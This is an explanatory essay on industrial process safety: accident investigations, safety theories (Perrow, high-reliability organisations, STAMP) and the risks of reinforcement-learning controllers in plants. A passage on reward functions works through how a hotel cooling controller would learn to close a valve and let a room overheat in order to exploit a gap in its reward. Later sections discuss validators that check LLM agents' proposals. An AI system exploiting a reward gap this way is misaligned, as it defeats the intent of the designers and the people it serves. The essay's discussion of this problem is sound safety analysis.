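HSE's five phases shorten the safety life cycle in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, whose first parts appeared in 1998. The full cycle begins earlier, with hazard analysis, and continues until the owner dismantles the system. The standard requires people to check the work of each phase before relying on it in the next.

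The standard divides the specification into two parts, and Hodgins lists the same two under HSE's first phase. The functional part states what the system must do, such as closing the inlet valve within two minutes when a tank is 90 per cent full. The integrity part states how reliably it must do so, such as failing no more than once in a hundred demands. The requirement missing from the batch reactor's specification belonged in the functional part, since a computer that never broke down would still have held the cooling water flow fixed.

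For this reason the standard sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but prescribes working methods, including reviews, tests and independent assessment, for systematic failures. HSE's study supports this distinction even if its percentages are unreliable, because it includes cases in which systems caused harm although little or nothing had broken.

There is less evidence on how well the methods work. The incidents HSE analysed happened before the standard. The average number of processing accidents a year in the French data tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012, but the ministry thinks the spread of automation may explain this. Hodgins believes that systematic failures have fallen more slowly than random ones, but gives no figures. He works for Endress+Hauser, an instrument maker, and his proposed solution includes software for setting up instruments.

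His example of a change that escapes review is convincing, though. Operators complain that a reading jumps about, so a technician adds damping, which smooths the signal by averaging it over time. On a steady rise, a typical damped reading lags behind the true value by about the damping time. Suppose a vessel will burst 30 seconds after its pressure passes the trip point, and the trip takes 20 seconds to stop the rise. With 15 seconds of damping, the trip finishes five seconds too late, even though the sensor, logic and valve would each pass a test. IEC 61508 requires anyone who modifies a safety system to return to the earliest phase the change affects. Here that is the specification, which should state how quickly the trip must respond.

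## What investigators concluded about automation

Each investigation covered one accident, so no investigator had to decide whether industrial plants in general need more automation or less. Comparing their findings partly answers that question.

| Accident | What was false or missing | Who or what acted on it | Safeguards that shared the fault | What investigators asked for, or found lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
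| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A light showed a valve's command, not its position | Operators | None: they turned down working pumps | Valve-position sensors; a meter for the margin to boiling |
| Bellingham, 1999 | Readings were minutes old | Controllers | Main and backup computers | Tests of database changes on a separate computer |
| Formosa, 2004 | No sign at the valve that the reactor was running | Operator | None: he overrode a working interlock | Control of bypasses |
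| Texas City, 2005 | Level reading fell as the tower filled | Operators | Other level instruments, unrepaired because of the same leaking valves | Automatic overfill protection; a material balance on screen |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Level reading stuck | Supervisors | Three alarms on the same gauge | A separate automatic cut-off |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Level reading about four feet low | Control program and remote operator | Automatic and manual pump stops | A spillway |
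| Bayer, 2008 | Steam flow shown to a heater that was off | Operators | None: both interlocks were bypassed | Training; a proper pre-start-up review |
| Puerto Rico, 2009 | No live level reading; dial probably wrong | Operators | The alarm on the same computer system | A separate automatic cut-off |
| Marshall, 2010 | Leak alarms were right but ambiguous | Controllers | None: they disbelieved the alarms | Team training |
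| San Bruno, 2010 | Pressure signals lost in an electrical fault | Regulating valves | Pressure instruments that lost power together | Automatic or remote shut-off valves |
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Sensing lines were on an isolated main | Gas regulators | The back-up regulator | Protection that no single error can defeat |
| Huntington Beach, 2021 | Leak alarms were right but gave the wrong place | Controllers | None: they disbelieved the alarms | Training; a safety management system |
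| Monaca, 2025 | Nothing false, but near-identical valve symbols | Engineer | Eleven administrative controls | An engineered control against backflow |

A reading or indicator light was wrong in eight of the 13 accidents, including Puerto Rico, where it was only probably wrong. In the other five, the information was late, missing, ambiguous or confusing. Usually people acted on the faulty information, but at San Bruno and in the Merrimack Valley, equipment responded to it automatically.

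The fourth column separates the accidents more usefully. In eight of them, one fault or gap weakened several safeguards. At Three Mile Island, Formosa, Bayer, Marshall and Huntington Beach, a safeguard worked, or very probably would have, and people turned it down, bypassed it or disbelieved it. Adding independent equipment is the obvious answer to a shared fault, but it helps less when people override working equipment, because they may override the new equipment too.

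Two accidents do not fit this division well. At San Bruno, a sound pipe would have withstood the rise in pressure caused by the false signal. At Buncefield, the cut-off switch was separate from the gauge but also failed, for a different reason.

### Three kinds of remedy

Investigators asked for automatic protection that needs no operator, for better information, and for designs that remove the hazard.

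The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board made the fullest case for automatic protection. Its main argument was that a manual system and an automatic one are unlikely to fail for the same reason. By the same reasoning, a plant that is normally controlled automatically might benefit from a human back-up, as long as that person has a reading independent of the automatic system. The operator at Taum Sauk did not have one.

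Automatic shutdown also needs a safe state to move to. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* why the US Navy can let its most junior sailors abort a landing on an aircraft carrier. The sailor can only make the situation safer, and there is usually little other traffic. But at a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

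Closing the inlet of a petrol tank is a safe fallback, like aborting the carrier landing, provided that the pipeline can withstand the resulting pressure surge. The damaged pipeline at Bellingham could not withstand such a surge. The Board allowed for these effects by suggesting that, for deliveries from a ship, a train or a refinery, diverting the flow or stopping a pump might work better than closing a valve.

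People may also come to depend on a cut-off, as the Buncefield supervisors depended on their alarms. A cut-off that has 0.02 hidden failures a year and is tested yearly has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. If the tank needs the cut-off once in ten years, it overflows about once in a thousand years (0.1 × 0.01). But if operators start letting the cut-off end ten deliveries a year, a hidden failure will usually cause an overflow before a test can reveal it, and the tank overflows about once in 50 years. The Board asked depots to keep records of all fuel movements and of the overfill system's operation for at least a year, which would show whether operators were relying on the cut-off in this way.

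In *Safety and Human Factors Considerations in Control Rooms*, Meshkati (2006) argues for keeping people in charge and designing the control room around them. Designers cannot foresee every failure, so someone has to deal with the ones they missed. He thinks automation moves error elsewhere instead of eliminating it, and that operators who rarely control a plant lose the skills they need when the automation fails. He cites 18 NTSB pipeline investigations over eight years. In ten of them, controllers' actions or the computers they used significantly affected the accident or the response. That is a good reason to study control rooms, but the count combines people and computers, so it cannot show which to change.

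Operators can get better information without more instruments. The Board wanted gauging systems to compare each tank's level with the planned delivery, the pipeline flow and the temperature, so that staff would learn of a stuck gauge before the tank filled to the level where its cut-off was needed. This would have helped at Buncefield, but less at Marshall, where the controllers had the pressure and volume readings and explained them away.

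Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy and protective systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a plant safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the design, for example by using a connector that fits only the right socket. The spillway that Taum Sauk lacked and the house regulators that the Merrimack Valley now has are further examples of this approach. The Board asked the designers of new fuel depots to consider changing the tops of tanks and rerouting any overflow, so that spilled petrol would not form a vapour cloud. Existing depots only had to come as close to this as was reasonably practicable. Designing out a hazard is cheapest before construction, and some hazards, such as the petrol in a depot, cannot be removed.

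### Where the remedies conflict

An automatic device prevents some operator errors but introduces sensor errors. The benefit usually outweighs the harm when the device is used to prevent tank overfills, but it did not in the Merrimack Valley.

Yet the best remedy there was probably still more automation, with a sensor on the right main. The amount of automation seems to matter less than whether the last safeguard takes its own measurement from the pipe or tank that can cause the harm.

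The findings on manual control are harder to reconcile. Preventing operators from overriding an interlock would have helped at Bayer and Formosa. But at Three Mile Island staff ended the leak by closing a valve from the control room, and in the Merrimack Valley a technician shut off the regulators. Manual control that lets people intervene when automation fails also lets them override it when it is working correctly. When a safe state exists, a plant can limit this risk by allowing manual action only towards that state, as on the aircraft carrier.

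### Perrow: some accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the Kemeny Commission, doubted that remedies like these could be enough for some plants. *Accidents, Normal* classifies systems by two properties. In a *complexly interactive* system, parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, as can happen when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. In a *tightly coupled* system, the steps follow one another without slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. If a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident normal, even if it is rare, because it arises from the system itself.

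Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. He wanted society to abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scale them back, or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack.

The theory is most persuasive as a warning against adding safeguards without limit, because each one brings parts that can fail or mislead. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island was an improvement made after an earlier failure. At Buncefield, the lever for testing the cut-off switch also disabled it.

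The theory applies to few of the accidents in the table. Perrow classes dams as linear systems, whose failures people can understand, and excludes accidents in which people made large, avoidable mistakes. At Taum Sauk the staff knew that the instrument pipes had moved, and the Buncefield gauge had stuck 14 times. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined and that it has little to offer policymakers.

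Even Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory less well than he suggests. Before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned the company of a nearly identical sequence, yet Perrow writes that the designers had not conceived of steam pockets misleading the operators.

Leveson and colleagues object to Perrow's practice of rating whole industries. Perrow rates aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. They also complain that Perrow puts manufacturing in the safest group even though chemical plants have many accidents. This criticism is unfair, since Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the dangerous systems. But they also quote Perrow's admission that he may have inferred some ratings from how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular.

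Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, tested Perrow's theory on 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, rather than starting from accidents. Wolf found a statistically significant link between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases, and suggests that budget decisions can tighten a plant's coupling. This gives Perrow some support, but it also makes such accidents look less inevitable, because managers can reverse budget decisions.

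### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found technical expertise, close attention to small problems, and front-line staff with the authority to act. The Board drew on this research in its advice to fuel depots. It wrote that such organisations expect their systems to fail, and that they value honest incident reports above a record of no injuries, because valuing that record can encourage people to hide injuries.

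Several of the plants clearly lacked these habits. If staff at the depot had worried about small failures, they would have asked why the gauge kept sticking, and with the same concern BP might have relied less on its low injury rate.

It is harder to show that the habits cause the safety. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers chose organisations with good records and then credited the practices they saw there. Organisations with the same practices but bad records would not have been in the sample. The organisations studied were also unusual because their technology changed slowly and safety was close to being their purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little disruption, whereas a refinery earns nothing while it is shut down.

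High-reliability researchers think experienced workers may sometimes have to work around foolish rules to keep a system safe. Bayer's operators probably thought they were doing this when they bypassed an interlock because the heater was too weak to meet its conditions. But Leveson and colleagues note that the information needed to tell good improvisation from bad is usually available only afterwards.

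### Leveson: accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Her model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, describes a hierarchy in which equipment controls the physical process, operators control the equipment, managers control the operators' work, and regulators oversee the company. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. Leveson lists four kinds of unsafe control, and the accidents in the table supply an example of each:

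- An action creates a hazard, as when the Merrimack Valley regulators opened.
- A necessary action is missing, as when nobody stopped the delivery at Buncefield.
- An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, as at Monaca.
- An action lasts too long or stops too soon, as when the pump kept running at Taum Sauk.

The model suits these accidents well because it can explain accidents in which nothing broke. Leveson and colleagues stress that reliability and safety are different properties. The Merrimack Valley regulators were reliable, since they did exactly what their designers intended, yet they were the immediate cause of the accident.

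CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for applying the model to an accident. The analyst draws the control hierarchy as it was before the accident, then works upwards from the physical process. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and why that made sense given the information it had.

One objection to STAMP is that it can explain any accident. Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. No accident could contradict this claim, and it does not help engineers decide which weakness in a plant to fix first. STAMP is easier to defend as a way to find good questions than as a theory that predicts where accidents will happen.

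The answers also depend on the evidence. *CAST Application* (Özay, 2022) analysed the Puerto Rico explosion using existing reports, and the main causes it gives, such as unreliable equipment and the lack of an automatic cut-off, largely repeat the CSB's. According to Özay's timeline, the gauge on a neighbouring tank had stuck earlier that day and an employee had climbed the tank to check its level, so the staff had recent evidence that their gauges were unreliable. Özay also writes that five million gallons overflowed, but that is the capacity of the whole tank, and the CSB puts the overflow at nearly 200,000 gallons.

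### Three analyses of Buncefield

The COMAH Competent Authority traced the Buncefield explosion to failures of a gauge and a switch, and traced those failures to the companies' management. It concluded that increasing pressure on staff had created a culture in which keeping fuel moving came first.

In *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, Elliott (2016) found that the duties of the terminal manager and the operations manager overlapped, as did those of Total's head office and HOSL's board. Elliott also treats the padlock as a rule that the manufacturer, TAV, had imposed on technicians. Writing down the rule and the reason for it would have informed the installers, and might have led TAV's engineers to look for a design that did not need a padlock.

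An AcciMap, based on a model by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, is a diagram that links the causes of an accident across levels, from physical events up to government. In *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), the Buncefield Accimap and Tripod teams used this method and Tripod, which also traces accidents back to conditions in the organisation, and placed the regulator among the causes. By their tentative count, HSE had held the depot's safety report for more than two years without finishing its assessment. The Competent Authority, which includes HSE, concentrated on the companies in its own account, although the Board had a separate brief to examine the regulators' work.

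The teams also noticed that nobody at the depot thought of a broken instrument as a change to the plant. If managers had, the supervisors' use of an alarm clock in place of a working gauge would have needed a safety review. This is perhaps the most useful idea in either re-analysis. Several of the teams' other entries end in question marks and are more discussion notes than findings.

### What accident reports cannot show

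Investigators know the outcome of an accident when they judge what led to it, and this can bias them. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic gas release. When they returned after the release, they called it an accident waiting to happen. Leveson tries to reduce this bias by asking why each action made sense at the time. Hindsight also affects which evidence investigators choose. The zero pressure reading at Marshall stands out in every account because readers know the pipe had burst, but the operators saw it among many other readings.

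Every investigator has to stop asking why at some point, and the facts of an accident do not determine where. Leveson, citing Rasmussen, writes that investigators often stop at the operator because tracing causes back through a human being is difficult. After Texas City, BP emphasised breaches of procedure, while the CSB traced the causes up to BP's board. One workable rule is to continue until reaching someone who could have prevented the accident by changing something, but in most of these cases several people could have.

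Perrow overstates slightly when he complains that investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant and that nobody examines plants with the same conditions and no accident. The CSB studied five years of start-ups at Texas City, and the NTSB compared the surge at Bellingham with earlier closures of the same valve. These comparisons are among the best evidence in the reports, but they come from plants that eventually had an accident.

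Successful automation is mostly absent from investigation reports, because a harmless shutdown rarely leads to an investigation. A few successes are mentioned in reports on accidents. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down within seconds, and the interlock at Formosa held its valve closed until the operator overrode it.

Automation can look worse as it spreads because its successes go unrecorded. Suppose 2,000 tanks each come close to overflowing once every ten years, which makes 200 close calls a year. Suppose also that an automatic trip fails one time in 100, and an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten.

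| Tanks with automatic trips | Overflows a year despite a trip | Overflows a year at other tanks | Total | Share involving a failed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9% |
| 95% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 66% |

Overflows fall by almost three-quarters, while the share involving failed automation rises from a tenth to two-thirds. Someone who read only the accident reports might wrongly conclude that automation had become the main danger. The rise in French accidents involving automation could be misread in the same way.

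Better evidence would count how often plants needed each safeguard and how often it worked. Wolf's study comes closer to this than the accident reports because it sampled refineries instead of accidents, but it measured resources, not automation. The Board asked fuel companies to pool their data on overfills, equipment failures and alarm defects. Pooling matters because, in the example above, a depot with 30 tanks would need its trips only three times a year, too few to distinguish a good trip from a poor one. All 2,000 tanks together would need them 200 times, enough to distinguish trips that fail twice from trips that fail 20 times.

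## What the accidents imply for learned controllers

Engineers wrote the rules that the controllers in these accidents followed, or built them into a spring and a diaphragm. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each result. Over many trials it learns to choose the next action from the current readings in a way that earns a high total reward. This way of choosing, called a policy, may consist of thousands of numbers that no engineer can read as a rule.

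Learned controllers have already operated valves in at least one chemical plant and adjusted cooling systems in several buildings. They use the same kinds of transmitters and valves as other controllers, so faults in those devices can affect them too.

### Where learned controllers run now

The chemical plant belongs to ENEOS Materials and is in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional controls could not keep the column's liquid level steady while also recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

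Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS and the control-system maker Yokogawa automated this job in stages. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). The controller then moved the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over manually during that time, and all the product met its specification.

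A revised version started in April 2022 and ran for most of a year before ENEOS formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2023) called this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. An ENEOS manager has since said that the system has run for more than four years without model-related problems and has cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the ordinary alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off and return to normal DCS control.

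These accounts come from the owner and the vendor, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Four years without a dangerous failure are also weak evidence about rare failures, as Shell's 19 safe furnace returns at Monaca were. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about three in four years. The lowest dangerous failure rate HSE accepts for an ordinary control system is one in about eleven years, and a single column would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate with the same confidence.

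The other prominent industrial case, Honeywell's Experion Cognition, is mostly an announcement. Honeywell introduced it in June 2026 as a system of AI agents that detect abnormal situations in a plant and recommend or make decisions about them. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge still planned to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it, although Honeywell's head of process automation said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The system's job is also harder than the one at Yokkaichi, since the operators in most of these accidents went wrong when handling abnormal situations.

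Trials in buildings provide more independent evidence, at lower stakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials, reported in 2022, in which a learned controller chose set points for the cooling systems of two commercial sites. It used 13 per cent less energy than the existing controller at one site and 9 per cent less at the other, and handed control back whenever it had no safe action available. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports that Silvestri and colleagues ran a learned controller in a real building for two months, and that it held the temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. It also cites an earlier survey in which only 11 per cent of studies of such controllers had tested them in a real building.

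Some systems that appear to be in operation only give advice. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the cooling valves of 104 hotel air-conditioning units. It runs in "shadow", meaning the system records the controller's choices but never carries them out.

### A tank with a frozen level sensor

Suppose a 100-cubic-metre tank is 60 per cent full when its level sensor freezes. Liquid flows in at 10 cubic metres an hour, and the controller regulates the level by moving the outlet valve. The set point is 65 per cent, so the controller closes the outlet to let the level rise. The reading stays at 60 per cent, so the outlet stays closed, and the remaining 40 cubic metres fill in four hours.

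A flow-balance check, like leak detection on a pipeline, compares the change in measured volume with the change calculated from the flow meters. Here the measured volume stays the same while liquid flows in, so the discrepancy grows by 10 cubic metres an hour. With a tolerance of 2 cubic metres, the check raises an alarm after 12 minutes.

| Time since the sensor froze | Sensor reading | True volume | Discrepancy | What happens |
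|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 m³ | 0 | Controller closes the outlet |
| 12 minutes | 60% | 62 m³ | 2 m³ | Balance check raises an alarm |
| 3 hours | 60% | 90 m³ | 30 m³ | A separate trip set at 90% would close the inlet |
| 4 hours | 60% | 100 m³ | 40 m³ | Tank is full |

The times are the same for a conventional controller and for a learned one that relies on the level reading. The check requires no knowledge of how the controller works, so it is useful for both.

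The check depends on the flow meters. At Texas City the outlet meter showed about a fifth of the feed leaving when almost nothing was. The same error here would delay the alarm only to 15 minutes, but a meter that showed 10 cubic metres an hour leaving would hide the fault. Small errors also add up, so the check has to restart every few hours. An inflow meter that reads 1 per cent high would use up the whole tolerance in 20 hours.

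A learned controller could do better than a conventional one if its inputs included both flows. It could learn to open the outlet when the level reading stopped responding to them. But it would have to encounter frozen sensors in training, and the simulator would have to calculate the reward from the true level instead of the sensor's reading.

Some evidence suggests that training on faults works. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) simulated drones that lost 30 per cent of the thrust from one motor. A controller trained on such faults coped, while a conventional one crashed after about seven seconds. The conventional controller had no provision for faults, so the comparison favoured the trained one. A weak motor is also a different problem from a false reading.

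Missing readings do less harm than false ones, because software can detect a gap more easily than a frozen sensor that keeps supplying normal-looking numbers. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) blanked out recent readings in 64 stretches of data before giving them to a learned simulator of a treatment plant. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2 per cent. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, raised the ammonium error by 6.3 per cent and the nitrate error by 9.6 per cent.

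False readings do more damage if a model keeps learning after installation, because they become training data. The hotel system's forecasting model updates itself every five minutes. Five checks screen out missing or physically impossible readings and limit how far any one reading can shift the model. Ali and colleagues argue that the next genuine reading then corrects any shift caused by a false one, but a sensor frozen at a plausible value would pass the range check and supply 48 false readings in a row over four hours.

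Filtering the readings more heavily can also backfire. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) simulated a ventilation controller that acted when readings crossed a threshold. Using the median of the last three readings, taken 15 minutes apart, delayed the controller's decisions. Its decisions matched those of a controller with perfect data less often than they did without the filter, although conditions in the building stayed close to ideal either way.

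### Commands, valve positions and cause and effect

The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. A learned controller has the same problem if its designers give it commands as inputs instead of measured valve positions.

If a valve sticks while the system is recording training data, opening the valve will appear to have no effect, and the controller may learn to make larger movements or to stop using that valve. The hotel system stores each command with the readings that follow. It also takes the measured valve position as an input, which should help it distinguish a stuck valve from an ineffective one if some valves stick during training.

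A model trained on accurate records of working valves can still learn the wrong relationship. Ali and colleagues built their first simulator from the building's operating records, in which open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened the valves when rooms got hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that opening a valve causes. An engineer writing a rule by hand would be unlikely to make that mistake. The team eventually abandoned the simulator, partly for this reason, and had the controller learn directly from recorded operation.

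### Pipes that change after training

A learned controller measuring pressure in the isolated main in the Merrimack Valley would almost certainly have opened the gas valves, as the regulators did, because any sensible policy responds to low pressure by letting in more gas.

Smaller changes are likely to cause more problems for a learned controller than for a conventional one. Engineers can look up a conventional controller's settings and check whether they still suit a wider pipe or a faster valve, but they can't look up the assumptions about the plant that a learned policy contains. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) compares policies trained on good and poor mathematical models of the same equipment. The policy trained on an accurate model tolerated small differences between the model and the equipment, while the one trained on a poor model did well in simulation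 but failed in physical experiments.

One common protection is a safety filter, a separate program that replaces any action it predicts will be unsafe. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a learned controller with such a filter on a simulated pendulum. When the pendulum was 30 per cent lighter than expected, the filter replaced the action on about 30 per cent of steps on average, with wide variation between runs. When the pendulum was 30 per cent heavier, it did so on 5 per cent of steps. The lighter pendulum swung faster than the filter predicted because the filter was still using the expected mass. On a simulated drone with a much wider safety margin, the filter replaced the action on at most 0.2 per cent of steps.

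If a controller and the filter meant to protect against its errors use the same outdated model, both can act wrongly, much as two regulators did when they relied on one isolated main. When a filter acts on 30 per cent of steps, the plant depends on it for normal operation rather than as a rarely used safeguard.

Researchers are applying similar checks to agents based on language models. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) propose using such agents to plan a plant's recovery from faults that its programmed logic does not cover. A separate validator, based on rules or a simulation, checks every proposal before it reaches the plant. *OperAItor* (2026) compares different validators on one simulated plant by how well the plant recovers and how often it has to stop, as well as by how many actions they accept.

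A validator is only as reliable as its model of the plant. Columbia Gas's digital map left out the sensing lines, so a simulator built from that map would have shown no hazard in disconnecting the old main.

### Start-ups and other rare states

Texas City, Bayer and Kuraray all had accidents during or soon after a start-up, when a learned controller has the least training data. *HOFLON* (2025), which deals with start-ups and product changes, explains that a controller trained on historical records has trouble judging actions that are not in those records. BP's tower at Texas City had 19 start-ups in five years, which would provide much less data than the steady running in between.

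A controller might also learn bad habits from the examples. One trained to imitate BP's crews would have learned to overfill the tower, as the crews did in most of those start-ups. The readings would not have shown how high the liquid went.

Simulation could help by letting a learned controller practise thousands of start-ups, including some with a weak heater. Bayer's operators had no comparable simulator training for the methomyl unit. The controller might also find a better route than fixed settings allow. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) simulated a polymer reactor that has to start from nothing and reach its target concentration at 350 kelvin. The reaction runs away at about 365 kelvin. Conventional controllers with more cautious settings avoid this but do not reach the target within 100 simulated hours. A learned policy can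 act aggressively at one stage and cautiously at the next, but the margin of about 15 kelvin leaves little room for error.

Training is unreliable. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some training runs on a simulated industrial benchmark found a good policy and others settled on a bad one. One of the methods tended to overestimate the value of extreme actions, so the controller learned to swing its controls abruptly between their limits. A plant therefore has to test the particular controller it plans to install, even if another controller trained the same way has performed well.

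### Limits on what the controller may do

Learned controllers might reduce the problem of bypassed limits. The crews at Bayer and Formosa overrode interlocks because they wanted to get on with the job. A learned valve controller cannot do that if it has no access to the interlock logic, even if an override would earn it more reward. But people can still bypass the limits around the controller, for the same reasons the crews did.

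Limits also have to restrict the right quantity. The hotel system uses a rule with no learned parts to keep a valve from moving more than ten percentage points every five minutes. This prevents violent swings, but it would not have protected the tank with the frozen sensor. A half-open outlet could still have closed in less than half an hour and stayed closed until the tank overflowed.

A limit on the measured level has a similar weakness. The ENEOS controller works within 5 per cent of its target level, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. If the level reading froze inside that band, nothing would appear to be wrong. The column's safety instruments are better protection, provided they have their own level sensor.

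### A reward in place of a specification

HSE traced 15 of the 34 incidents it analysed to the specification. For a learned controller, much of the specification is the reward function, the formula that scores each result. A missing term is like a missing line in a written specification, but more dangerous. The missing line matters only if the plant happens to enter a situation it should have covered, whereas training searches for whatever scores highest and so tends to find the gap.

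The hotel controller is a good example. Its reward adds a comfort score, which runs from −1 for a room far from its target temperature to 0 for a comfortable one, and an energy score. Comfort has a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. Suppose the energy score also gave up to +1 for using less than the target amount. Leaving out two further penalties for moving and opening the valve, the totals would be:

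- comfortable room, energy use on target: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0
- valve closed, room far too hot: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2

The controller would therefore learn to close the valve and let the room overheat. Ali and colleagues recognised this and gave no credit for using less than the target, which lowers the second total to −0.4.

The designers dealt with this problem before the controller had moved a real valve, which is an advantage of training in simulation or running in shadow. The same search that exploits a gap can reveal it early, if somebody checks how the controller earns its reward. There was no such warning with HSE's batch reactor, whose computer held the cooling water at its starting flow. However, a simulator can expose only the hazards it includes. A reward based on product quality and steam use will not discourage an overflow if the simulated tank cannot overflow.

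### Learned fault detection

Machine learning can also be used to detect faults while a conventional controller runs the plant. Such a detector learns the normal pattern of readings and raises an alarm when they depart from it. It could have detected the stuck gauge at Buncefield, and a false alarm would only have distracted the operators.

Published results look much better on simulated plants than on real ones. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (*Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, 2026) tested 30 fault detectors on a standard simulated chemical process and on a small real distillation plant with 34 sensors and actuators. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of faults it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.859 on the simulated process and 0.532 on the real plant, where no detector scored above 0.718.

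Those real-plant scores are lower than they may sound. In one of the test sets, 41 per cent of the data came from faulty periods. A detector that raised its alarm permanently would score about 0.58 on the plain version of F1, and the 30 detectors averaged 0.538. (Hartung and colleagues used a version that penalises one long alarm covering several faults, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

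They give three reasons for the drop: real faults develop gradually, real sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier, and feedback control hides faults. If a column starts to lose heat, for example, its controller adds steam to keep the temperature normal, so the first sign of trouble is an unusual valve movement. That sign could be less informative at a plant like Yokkaichi, where staff say the learned controller sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of.

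Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, looked at false alarms more directly. The study added artificial disturbances to recorded data from the same simulated process and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks, but several resemble ordinary instrument faults. Each of the 11 detectors was allowed to flag at most 0.1 per cent of normal readings. With a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, that limit allows about three false alarms a day, while a limit of 1 per cent would allow about 29.

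The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged at the 0.1 per cent limit. The classical detectors use older statistical and machine-learning methods.

| Disturbance | Real loop, classical | Real loop, neural network | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensors pinned at an abnormal value | 1.00 | 0.10 | not tested | not tested |
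| Small, plausible set-point changes | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Old readings replayed as current ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No detector caught the replayed readings, which looked normal because they had been recorded during normal operation. One detector, which measures how fast readings change, missed the pinned sensors. It gave them lower anomaly scores than healthy sensors because a pinned sensor has no noise. Detectors that compare levels found them easily because the pinned value was far from normal. At Buncefield the gauge froze at an ordinary level, which would have been harder for both types to detect. The flow balance would still have worked if the supervisors had had the flow readings.

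The two studies differ in their results for neural networks. In Hartung's tests on the real plant, the best neural network beat the best classical method, averaging 0.624 to 0.562, while in Blakely's tests neural networks did much worse. One likely reason is that Blakely altered recorded data, so no controller could react and hide the disturbance. That probably made the classical methods look better than they would in service. More data from working plants would help settle this, and *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) provides some from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

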